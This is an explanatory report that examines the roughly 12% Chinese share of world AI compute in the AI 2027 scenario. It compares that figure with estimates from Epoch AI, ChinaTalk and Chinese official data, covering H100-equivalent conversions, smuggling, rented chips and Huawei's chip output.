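# China's share of world AI compute and its domestic chip capacity in the AI 2027 scenario

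## What is AI compute, and how is a country's share of it measured?

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips built to train and run AI models. Training produces a model, such as the one behind a chatbot, and inference runs the finished model for its users. Both consist mostly of many multiplications and additions, which AI chips carry out in parallel. Companies install these chips in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, the American company Nvidia accounted for roughly half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of their combined capacity. Google and Amazon also design AI chips. The largest designer in China is Huawei, which sells its AI chips under the name Ascend.

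Compute limits how large a country's models can be, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many users its companies can serve. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 for this reason. Forecasts of the competition between the two countries usually include each one's share of the world's compute. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, puts China's share at about 12%. Published estimates run from about 5% to 14%, and much of that spread comes from analysts counting different things.

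### The parts of an AI chip

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the complete packaged device. Manufacturers print many dies at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon, and then cut them apart. According to Epoch AI, one or more processor dies (also called "logic dies") do the arithmetic in an AI chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to them. It consists of stacks of ordinary memory dies that hold the model's data and pass it to the processor through thousands of very fine wires. The processor sits idle if the memory is too slow, and ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* describes this problem as the reason HBM exists. In the last step, advanced packaging, manufacturers mount the processor dies and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM in this way.

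The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's processor dies and does the packaging. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A shortage of any one part limits the number of finished chips.

Huawei's Chinese suppliers are SMIC, a contract manufacturer that makes the processor dies, and CXMT, which makes the memory. But Huawei has relied heavily on foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei can therefore sell far more chips in a year than China could make by itself.

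### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them means little. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The usual rule, which Epoch AI applies in its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, is:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

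"Peak" means the maximum on the specification sheet, and "8-bit" means the chip multiplies numbers that are 8 bits long. The H100's peak is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

The H20, for example, is rated at about 296 trillion operations per second, or 15% of the H100's rating. Nvidia designed it for Chinese customers after US rules of October 2023 barred its stronger chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk tries to count every chip available to Chinese firms, estimates that Chinese buyers legally purchased 1,495,352 H20s. Multiplying by the unrounded ratio, 0.1496, gives 223,658 H100 equivalents (H100e), though only the first two digits are worth keeping because the figure comes from a model.

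Whether the H20s should be discounted that much depends on how they are used. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but gave it unusually fast memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory, often limits how fast a model can write an answer, because the chip spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference. Taken literally, that would make the same shipment worth over 1.5 million H100e for serving users, nearly seven times the standard figure.

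H100e also doesn't measure how quickly chips exchange data, which matters for large training runs that use thousands of them. To satisfy the export rules of the time, Nvidia slowed the links between H800s, an earlier chip it made for China, but left their arithmetic speed roughly unchanged. Each H800 therefore still counts as one full H100e.

H100e also leaves out software and reliability. A chip with poor software reaches a smaller fraction of its rated speed, and Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that breakdowns during a large training run can be extremely costly. Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to fall short of their H100e rating in use because Huawei's programming tools are far less mature than Nvidia's. A Chinese total in H100e therefore includes Ascend chips, which the unit probably overvalues for nearly every use, as well as H20s, which it undervalues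 for inference because it leaves out memory.

Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, because training is usually limited more by a chip's arithmetic speed than by its memory. For inference, it has begun publishing a separate index that also includes memory and the links between chips. Its hardware research page, *AI chips*, reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If the newest systems account for the difference, a country that cannot buy them is falling behind in inference faster than its share of H100e suggests.

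Converting a compute total to H100 equivalents (H100e) requires a chip speed in the same number format as the total. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, about half its 8-bit speed. Chinese totals often use 16-bit speeds. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites 788 exaflops for China in June 2025, an exaflop being a million trillion operations per second. That is about 800,000 H100e at the H100's 16-bit speed, and using the 8-bit speed by mistake would halve the result to about 400,000.

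Even a careful estimate can depend on the same factor of two. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, the standard rule compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, because the chip gains nothing from shorter numbers. The Ascend 910C is rated at 780 to 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has no published 8-bit rating. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that its 8-bit speed is about double, which makes one 910C worth nearly 0.8 of an H100. Without an 8-bit mode, it would be worth 0.4. The assumption seems reasonable, but most of Huawei's estimated 2025 output in H100e depends on it.

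### Stock and additions

A country's stock of compute is all it has accumulated by a given date, and its additions are what it acquires in a year. You et al. estimate that Huawei's Ascend chips added 180,000 H100e to the stock in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, for a total of 710,000.

The distinction matters more for AI chips than for most capital goods because the additions grow so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that pace were steady, the latest year's chips would make up 60% of the computing power ever sold, so a country's share of the stock would depend mostly on its recent purchases. For example, if a country holds 12% of the stock and receives 5% of the next year's additions, the world's stock grows from 100 units to 250 while the country's grows from 12 to 19.5. Its share drops to 7.8% even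 though it has lost no chips. It would need 12% of the additions to keep its original share.

Most published figures for AI compute stocks are running totals of chip sales. You et al. do not subtract chips that have been retired or have failed, even though they estimate that chips typically last three to six years, and ChinaTalk's count does not subtract burnt-out chips either. This overstates the share of whichever country has the older hardware.

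A chip that has been sold may not be running yet. Nvidia and its competitors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and Epoch AI notes that installation can then take weeks or months. With the world's stock growing 2.5-fold a year, a three-month delay would leave about a fifth of all compute sold not yet running. A country whose stock grows more slowly has a smaller fraction waiting to be installed, so its share of running chips is higher than its share of chips sold. If its stock grew by half each year, with the same delay, 10% of the chips sold would be a little over 11% of the chips running.

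### Owned, located and used compute

Owned compute is what a country's firms have bought, located compute is what sits inside its borders, and used compute is what its firms run their work on, regardless of where the chips are or who owns them. The three can differ greatly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.7 million H100e for the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. OpenAI owned very little of it, and the rest belonged to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, which rent out computing over the internet.

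An invented example shows how a country's share depends on what is counted. Suppose the world has 10 million H100e, and vendors' records show 500,000 of that sold to companies in one country, which install all of it at home. Measured by sales, the country has 5%. Smugglers have also brought in 500,000 that the vendors sold to buyers elsewhere, so a full count of the chips inside the country would find 1 million, or 10%. The country's firms also rent 400,000 in data centres abroad, so measured by use, the country has 1.4 million, or 14%. The world total is still 10 million, because it already included the smuggled and rented chips as sales to other buyers.

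Whoever bought the smuggled chips owns them, so a perfect count of ownership would also reach 10%. Actual ownership figures omit these chips because analysts build the figures from vendor disclosures.

Estimates for China fall in much the same order. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, based on customs records and including chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk also counts smuggled and rented chips and estimates 2.8 million H100e out of 20 million, or 14%. All three estimates could be roughly right because they measure different things.

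The same chip can also be counted in several countries' totals. The largest item of rented compute that ChinaTalk lists is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which it links to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, and to the American cloud company Oracle. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance rents them, they are American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. Shares from studies that use different definitions can therefore add up to more than 100%.

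Some researchers compile lists of known AI data centres instead of using sales and customs data. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, uses such a list to chart national capacity, measured in 16-bit operations. It treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the same kind of data, found that customers can reach many systems remotely, so a system's location does not establish who uses it.

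The right definition depends on the question. Used compute is the better measure of what Chinese developers can train this year. Located compute is closer to what they could still count on if Washington cut off their access to foreign data centres, because chips already in China would be hard to take back.

### Share by speed and share by power

Some forecasters measure compute in gigawatts of electric power, partly because companies disclose power more readily than chip counts. A country with less efficient chips than the rest of the world has a larger share by power than by speed. Chip efficiency varies widely. Nvidia's 2024 B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its 2020 A100, according to Epoch AI. If a country had 10% of the world's H100e, all on chips that drew three times as much power per unit of speed as everyone else's, it would draw 30 units of power against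 90 for the rest of the world, or 25% of the total.

The number of H100e per gigawatt also changes from year to year. OpenAI's fleet ran on about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 103,000 and 1.7 million H100e. A gigawatt therefore corresponded to about half a million H100e at the first date and about 0.9 million at the second. Epoch AI also estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because of servers, cooling and other overheads. Comparing one country's chip power with another's site power would thus introduce an error of roughly a factor of two.

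## What does AI 2027 say about China's chips?

*AI 2027* describes month by month how AI systems might overtake human researchers during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario on 3 April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Dean, then a Harvard computer science student, wrote the accompanying forecast of the world's AI chips. The leading companies in the scenario, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, are fictional.

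AI 2027 describes its figures up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than its later ones, because the earlier figures mostly extend existing trends. China's 12% share of world AI compute is one of the earlier figures.

### The "Mid 2026" passage

By mid-2026 in *AI 2027*, export controls and a lack of government support have left China short of compute. It still maintains about 12% of the world's total by smuggling banned chips made in Taiwan, buying older chips, and making its own, which are about three years behind the frontier. The older hardware is harder to work with, and DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's.

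In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the Chinese stock at 3 million H100e, up from 1.5 million a year earlier. They divide the increase by source, and the last two columns below follow by division:

| Chips added, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Number | H100e | H100e per chip | Part of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 | 7.5 | 30% |
| Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 2 million | 800,000 | 0.4 | 53% |
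| Legal imports, such as the H20 | about 1 million | 250,000 | 0.25 | 17% |

Huawei supplies over half of the new compute, so the 12% depends more on Huawei's output than on smuggling.

Also in mid-2026, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research. A collective led by DeepCent now uses almost 50% of the country's AI compute, and over 80% of new chips go to a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that these shares are not higher because recommendation algorithms and other existing services tie up much of the remaining compute, many chips sit in small, scattered clusters, and companies had already ordered some of the new chips for other purposes. The zone's share of new chips passes 90% by the end of the year. The zone already has enough electric power for the world's largest single cluster, but it is at least a year away from having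 enough chips to fill such a cluster.

By February 2027, the zone has 2 million H100e, or 40% of Chinese compute, which implies a national stock of 5 million. This nearly agrees with the mid-2026 figures. China would have added 2 million H100e since then, and the zone's 80% to 90% share of new compute would be 1.6 to 1.8 million.

By August 2027, the zone has 60% of Chinese compute, or 5 million H100e, which implies a national total of about 8.3 million. China's share of world compute has fallen to 10%, compared with 20% for OpenBrain alone and 70% for all American companies together. The story attributes all of China's 10% to DeepCent, which gives OpenBrain twice as much compute as DeepCent. But according to the footnotes, DeepCent uses the zone's 60% of Chinese compute plus another 15% from outside it. That total of 75% would be 7.5% of world compute, and OpenBrain would have about 2.7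 times as much as DeepCent.

### How the Compute Forecast reaches the world total

The world totals behind these shares come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expects a given area of silicon to do 1.35 times as much computation each year as the year before, and manufacturers to produce 1.65 times as much silicon for AI chips. Together, these increases would make world AI compute grow about 2.25-fold a year.

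| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per unit of silicon (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Silicon produced, in H100-sized chips | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| New compute, in H100e | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock at year's end, in H100e | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

Dean assumes that chips last about four years, so in most years the stock grows by slightly less than the new compute added. His speed figure for 2027 is 2.4, instead of the 2.2 that the ordinary trend would give, because it includes a small increase for AI systems that help design chips.

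The scenario's 12% roughly fits these totals. If growth were steady during 2026, the world would have about 27 million H100e at mid-year, and China's 3 million would be 11% of that. The same calculation for mid-2025 gives China 1.5 million out of about 12 million, or 12%.

Dean expects advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit AI chip production through 2027. Processor wafers are more plentiful. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced families of production lines. He expects raw capacity for both packaging and HBM to double each year. But newer designs are harder to make, which he estimates reduces that growth by a factor of 1.2, to about 1.65-fold a year.

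The forecast is based mainly on TSMC and SK Hynix, which it says have about 90% and 60% of their markets, and it assumes that other manufacturers will follow similar trends. This assumption is weak for SMIC and CXMT because export controls restrict the equipment that Chinese manufacturers can buy. The forecast mentions SMIC only to say that Chinese production will grow but remain years behind in efficiency, and it does not mention CXMT. It therefore does not estimate how many chips China can make, and the figure of two million Ascend 910Cs in the scenario's footnote is not based on a production model.

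This gap matters most in 2027, when the world adds 60 million H100e. To hold 12% of the stock at both the start and end of 2027, China would have to grow from 4.8 million H100e to 12 million. That increase of over 7 million is more than twice its stock in mid-2026.

### From ownership to use

Dean next divides the world's compute among its owners. He bases the large American companies' shares on reported purchases and announced spending. For China, he gives the "Big Four" technology companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) a combined share of 9% at the end of 2024 and 8% at the end of 2027. Both figures are higher than the roughly 5% that Epoch AI later estimated for all Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

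The Big Four's share falls only slightly because Dean expects US export controls to remain poorly enforced and Chinese chip production to increase. Their holdings would still grow tenfold, from about 0.8 million H100e to 8 million. He says China's total is significantly higher than the Big Four's because smugglers supply other Chinese buyers.

He then estimates how much compute China uses. He assumes that Chinese developers use everything the Big Four own, plus half of the compute owned by the "rest of the world", which covers all owners outside the Big Four and the United States. He includes this half because much of that compute is in Malaysia and Singapore, where he thinks Chinese firms probably use it or smuggle it home. At the end of 2024, the Big Four and the "rest of the world" each own 9%, so his estimate is 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%, which he rounds to 14%.

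For 2027, Dean expects China's use to stay "at around 13%" of world compute, but his method gives 10.5%. The "rest of the world" category has shrunk to 5% by then, and adding half of it to China's own 8% makes 10.5%. China would have to use all of the category's compute to reach 13%. The difference is 2.5 million H100e out of a world total of 100 million. The lower figure is also closer to the 10% that China has in the story by August 2027.

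Only part of this compute goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Dean expects China to devote 90% of its compute to AGI development by the end of 2027, which would be about 12% of the world's total (90% of 13%). He gives two different figures for the starting point. In one passage, China devotes 20% of its compute to AGI in late 2024, or 3% of the world's total, which is consistent with a 14% share. In the other, it devotes 40%, or 2% of the world's total, although 40% of 13% would be about 5%. The 40% looks like a slip. The starting point doesn't affect the 2027 figure, but it does affect how large a change the forecast requires. From 20%, Chinese companies would have to more than quadruple, within three years, the share of their compute devoted to AGI.

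### Which chips count

Dean counts only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,000 and a TPP of at least 4 per square millimetre of silicon. TPP, a measure from the US export rules, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100's TPP is about 15,800.

The H20 fails both tests. Its TPP is only about 2,400, and its die is the same size as the H100's, so its TPP per square millimetre is about 2.9. Yet Kokotajlo and Lifland name the H20 among the legal imports that add 250,000 H100e to China's stock. They value these imports at an average of 0.25 H100e each, while an H20 is worth 0.15.

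By contrast, Kokotajlo and Lifland count the Ascend 910C as 0.4 of an H100, half the 0.8 that its TPP of about 12,500 to 12,800 implies. They give no reason, but they may have compared its 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, or lowered the figure because Huawei's chips perform worse in practice. The 7.5 H100e that they assign to each GB300 probably reflects its very fast 4-bit arithmetic, since a GB300 contains two processors and Dean rates Nvidia's earlier B200 processor at only 2.5 times the H100 at 16 bits.

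Applying the TPP standard strictly would add 800,000 H100e for Huawei's chips and remove up to 250,000 for the legal imports. China would then have about 3.55 million H100e in mid-2026, or 13% of the world's stock instead of 11%. The two errors partly cancel, and the 12% figure lies between these two shares.

### "Why America Wins"

Some readers objected that the scenario underestimated China, and the AI Futures Project answered them in a follow-up post, "Why America Wins". The post estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. It expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even with continued smuggling and more domestic production. It cites as support a survey that sorts over 500 AI supercomputers by location.

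The 15% is the highest of several figures that the same group of authors gives for China:

| Source | Date | What the figure covers | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | End of 2024 | Compute that China uses | 14% |
| Dean | End of 2027 | Compute that China uses | About 13% |
| Dean, summary | Through 2027 | Not specified | About 12% |
| *AI 2027* | Mid-2026 | Compute in China | About 12% |
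| *AI 2027* | August 2027 | Compute that China has | 10% |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 to 2027 | Not specified | About 15% |

A difference of one or two percentage points is unimportant in estimates this rough. The difference between 10% and 15% matters more, because by the end of 2027 it would amount to 5 million H100e, more than China's entire stock in mid-2026.

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions, and cites public reports that they are spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. It concludes that the gap will stay the same size. But a quarter of the money at 1.6 times the price buys about 16% as much compute as American companies get. If the rest of the world kept its 10% share, China would receive about 12% of the year's new compute, and its share of the world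 total would slowly fall from 15% towards 12%. Public spending figures probably miss many smuggled chips, so China's share of new compute could be higher.

The AI Futures Project argues that China can lag the United States by only three to six months, despite having a fifth as much compute, because progress depends on how much compute a single project has. American compute is divided among many companies, with Google holding about 15% of the world's total and OpenAI 5% to 10%. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, has barely 1%. In the scenario, China starts to combine its compute in 2026 and puts 10% of the world's total into one national project. The leading American project has 15% to 20%, so its advantage is at most two to one.

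The AI Futures Project says these numbers already favour China, because they rest on the assumptions that Washington enforces its controls poorly and that China pools almost all of its compute within about a year while American companies barely pool theirs. However, 10% out of 15% is only two-thirds of China's compute. Dean has China devoting 90% of its compute to AGI, and with his figures the Chinese effort would have 12% of the world's compute against 20% for the American leader, a somewhat smaller gap.

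The post also considers whether Chinese talent could make up for the missing chips. It argues that companies in both countries constantly learn each other's methods, so neither can keep a large lead in algorithms, and that researchers need compute to test their ideas. It estimates, from its own model of automated research rather than from measurement, that a thousandfold increase in talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, so a Chinese workforce two to four times larger would make little difference. As a check, it notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

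### Why domestic chips would come too late

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect China to make enough of its own chips to matter by 2027. It accepts that Huawei's chips are almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but says Huawei gets the advanced wafers for them from TSMC. It expects that as the United States tightens its export controls, Huawei will have only the wafers it can smuggle in.

SMIC is the alternative, but it produces fewer working chips per wafer, and they perform worse. To catch up fully, it would need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer circuits than older methods. Only ASML, a Dutch company, has built EUV machines. The post predicts that China will need many years to develop its own.

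Domestic chips would also cost more. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, the post's example, needs about twice the processor wafer area and twice the memory area to match the computing speed and memory bandwidth of Nvidia's leading server. The AI Futures Project estimates that this roughly doubles the manufacturing cost, even though Huawei uses Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory. The disadvantage could grow if Huawei had to rely on SMIC and CXMT.

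If chips do 1.35 times more computation per unit of silicon each year, as on Dean's trend, being "three years behind" means getting about 2.5 times less computation from the same area. A country can make up for that by producing more chips, but only if it has enough wafers and memory.

The post's argument is hard to reconcile with the scenario's two million Ascend 910Cs, which provide over half of China's new compute in the year to mid-2026. The AI Futures Project counts Huawei chips with TSMC wafers in its estimate of Chinese compute, so "domestic" chips may include many that are Chinese only in design. The scenario's footnote doesn't divide the two million between TSMC and SMIC. Better enforcement could stop these chips if most of them needed TSMC wafers, but domestic production would already matter by 2026 if SMIC could make most of them.

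The conclusion also depends on when AI begins to speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive period to be 2027 to 2028. With mediocre enforcement of the controls, it thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strong enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment and components could delay this to the late 2030s. The project concedes that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s.

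The authors' forecasts make that later date a serious possibility. In notes added to *AI 2027* during 2025, they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030, and in July 2025 the authors revised their model, making its median for that milestone a year and a half later.

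## How much AI compute does China have?

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had legally acquired about 1.2 million H100e of AI chips, including Huawei's, or 6% of the world's stock. Smuggled chips bring the total inside China to about 1.9 million. Adding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad gives about 2.8 million, or 14%. The 12% in *AI 2027* falls between China's share with rented chips and its share without them, so its accuracy depends on whether rented chips should count.

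### Epoch AI's ownership data

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. It took the number of chips each vendor sold and divided them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It estimated that Google owned about 25%, or 5 million H100 equivalents, which implies a world total of about 20 million.

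Chinese purchases are easier to identify than most because Nvidia and AMD designed separate chips for China to comply with US export rules. Epoch AI assigns the vast majority of these chips, along with Huawei's Ascend chips, to Chinese buyers. Its Huawei numbers have weaker support because they come from outside analysts rather than company accounts.

The 5% excludes smuggled and rented chips, as well as chips from every Chinese designer except Huawei. The sales data behind it, Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, cover only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Including the other Chinese designers would add about one percentage point.

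Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a separate work from Dean's forecast of the same name, puts China's share in the same data at about 11% when measured by electric power. That would mean China's chips draw more than twice as much power per H100e as everyone else's. The scenario measures compute by speed, so the closeness of its 12% to this 11% means little.

As late as November 2025, Tao cited Epoch AI for a Chinese share of about 15%, the same figure the AI Futures Project had used. China's actual share did not fall by two-thirds in five months. The AI Futures Project based its 15% on a list of known AI supercomputers. If such a list misses a larger fraction of American systems than of Chinese ones, it overstates China's share even though it understates China's total in H100e.

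### Epoch AI's customs data

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a second estimate, based on tracking chips across borders. Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records can cover most of the world's supply near its source, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). After adding the chips that China makes itself, Epoch AI finds that about 10% of the compute supplied since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

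The data run to June 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an American investment newsletter. China received 18% of the chips but slightly under 10% of the compute, so its average chip was about half as fast as the average elsewhere.

The 10% isn't directly comparable with the ownership figure because it has a later cut-off. If sales grew steadily at 2.5-fold a year, over a third of the compute in the customs data arrived in the first half of 2026. Banyan Hill reports that the American share of new compute was 60% to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Everyone else's share therefore shrank, and if China's shrank in proportion, China would have had about 11% of the stock at the end of 2025, or 2.2 million H100e.

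That is about twice the figure from the ownership data, and smuggling probably explains much of the difference. A customs-based count includes more or fewer smuggled chips depending on which country's records it uses. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Most of those servers would therefore be counted in China using the Chinese records but in Malaysia using the Malaysian ones. Other smuggled chips may appear in neither country's records. The customs estimate is therefore good evidence that China holds much more compute than vendors knowingly sold it, but it can't measure smuggling by itself.

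### ChinaTalk's count

In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk tried to add up every chip available to Chinese companies, including those they rent. His total is about 2.8 million H100e:

| Source of compute | H100e | 90% range | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
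| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate. Before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100, and Zakaria estimates that they bought about 198,000, equivalent to 62,000 H100e. He is less sure of this number than of the later ones because Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide. Over the next year they bought H800s and A800s (a version of the A100 for the Chinese market) totaling about 155,000 H100e. The H20 then added about 224,000 H100e, nearly half of all legal imports. AMD's equivalent of the H20, the MI308X, added about 22,000 H100e.

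Huawei accounts for 78% of the Chinese-designed compute, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Nine smaller designers supply the remaining 204,000 H100e. The largest, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, had sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but these are so slow that they amount to only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon's 170,000 chips amount to 44,000 H100e. Figures for several of the smallest designers stop around June 2025, so this part of the count is slightly low for the end of the year.

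The estimate of China's total compute depends on how Huawei's chips are converted into H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI assumes that the 910C has a fast 8-bit mode. If it doesn't, the total falls by about 250,000 H100e, which is more than all nine smaller chip designers supply combined.

Zakaria uses a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and counts each as one H100e. He adds 312,000 H100e for 2025 from his own simulation. Epoch AI later estimated a higher median of 660,000 through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

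Rented compute is the largest item in the total and the least certain. Zakaria simulates it from known clusters abroad and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. He asked all four major American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would tell him. Some chips may also be counted twice, since a chip shipped to Malaysia could appear in the rental estimate as capacity there and in the smuggling estimate as a chip taken into China.

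The 90% range for the total is probably too wide. Zakaria's bounds of 1.8 and 4.8 million are the sums of the four estimates' low ends and high ends. The true total would reach either extreme only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. They may not be fully independent, because secrecy about Chinese purchases could make both the smuggled and the rented estimates too low. Even the narrower range implies a Chinese share of 11% to 20% of the world's stock.

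### The estimate from demand

The next day, Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk published an estimate of how many chips China has. He inferred it from how much computing the country's AI services and research need, without using chip shipments.

Corvino estimates that inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. The largest share, about 50,000, serves businesses that connect their own software to a model. He bases this figure on American data. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organisations each used over a trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) a year and about 9,000 used over 10 billion, for a total of at least 290 trillion. At his rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, this usage alone would keep about 41,000 H100e busy. He adds rough allowances for other American companies and assumes that Chinese demand is 40% of the American total.

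He estimates that recommendation algorithms on apps such as Douyin use another 30,000 H100e, and that surveillance, military and industrial uses take 45,000, the number he is least confident in. Roughly 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000 H100e.

Chips that serve users are idle for part of the day, so Corvino divides the 237,000 by a utilisation rate of 55%. This gives about 431,000 H100e installed for inference.

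To estimate training compute, he starts with DeepSeek's V3 model, which the company said took 2.788 million H800-hours to train. He raises this by half because he thinks Chinese companies understate their compute. He then estimates how many training runs and experiments China's companies and state laboratories carry out, and reaches 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months of the year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so the work requires about 128,000 H100e.

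Together, inference and training need about 558,000 H100e. Corvino then divides this by 20%, his estimate of the share of China's fleet operating at any moment, to get a total of 2.8 million H100e.

The two authors did not compare results until both had finished, and ChinaTalk takes the match as a sign that it may be on the right track. But the match depends heavily on the 20% figure, which Corvino chose based on conversations and the range others commonly propose. He considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. At 25%, the total would be 2.2 million, and the two results would no longer match closely.

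The last step also appears to count some idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips that are running at a given moment, so he should divide the number of running chips by 20%. About 271,000 chips are running (237,000 for inference and a yearly average of 34,000 for training), which gives a total of about 1.4 million. Instead, he divides 558,000, which already includes chips that are idle overnight or between training runs.

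A stock of 2.8 million would then mean that four out of five Chinese chips are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. That is hard to believe, because the companies holding these chips also rent about a million H100e abroad.

With the correction, Corvino's range for utilisation gives 0.9 to 2.7 million H100e. His work makes a total far outside the low millions unlikely, but it gives little reason to prefer 2.8 million to, say, 1.9 million.

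### The Chinese government's figure

According to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's count, a speech on the website of the Chinese government's National Data Administration put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025.

The comment does not specify the number format of the official total. The total equals about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the world's stock, at the H100's 16-bit speed, but 0.8 million, or 4%, at its 8-bit speed.

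The 16-bit reading is more likely because, as Tao notes, the official total for June 2025 (788 exaflops) was in that format. The lower reading would also put all the AI compute in China at only two-thirds of what Chinese companies had legally acquired.

But the 16-bit reading implies that China doubled its compute in six months by adding about 800,000 H100e. Huawei's output and ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling total about 840,000 H100e for the whole of 2025. IDC, a market-research company, had projected only 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year. Officials may have begun to count data centres that they previously missed.

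Rating the same chips at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision would also double the official figure. A total that mixed the two formats would be between 0.8 and 1.6 million H100e. The official figure is therefore a weak check on the other estimates. It is most useful for testing very high ones, because it supports at most about 1.6 million H100e inside China, unless data centres fail to report smuggled chips.

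### Reconciling the estimates

The estimates disagree mostly because they count different things, so the table arranges them by what they count. Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, with China using 13% to 14% of it, which implies 2.4 million for China. The last column compares each estimate with that figure.

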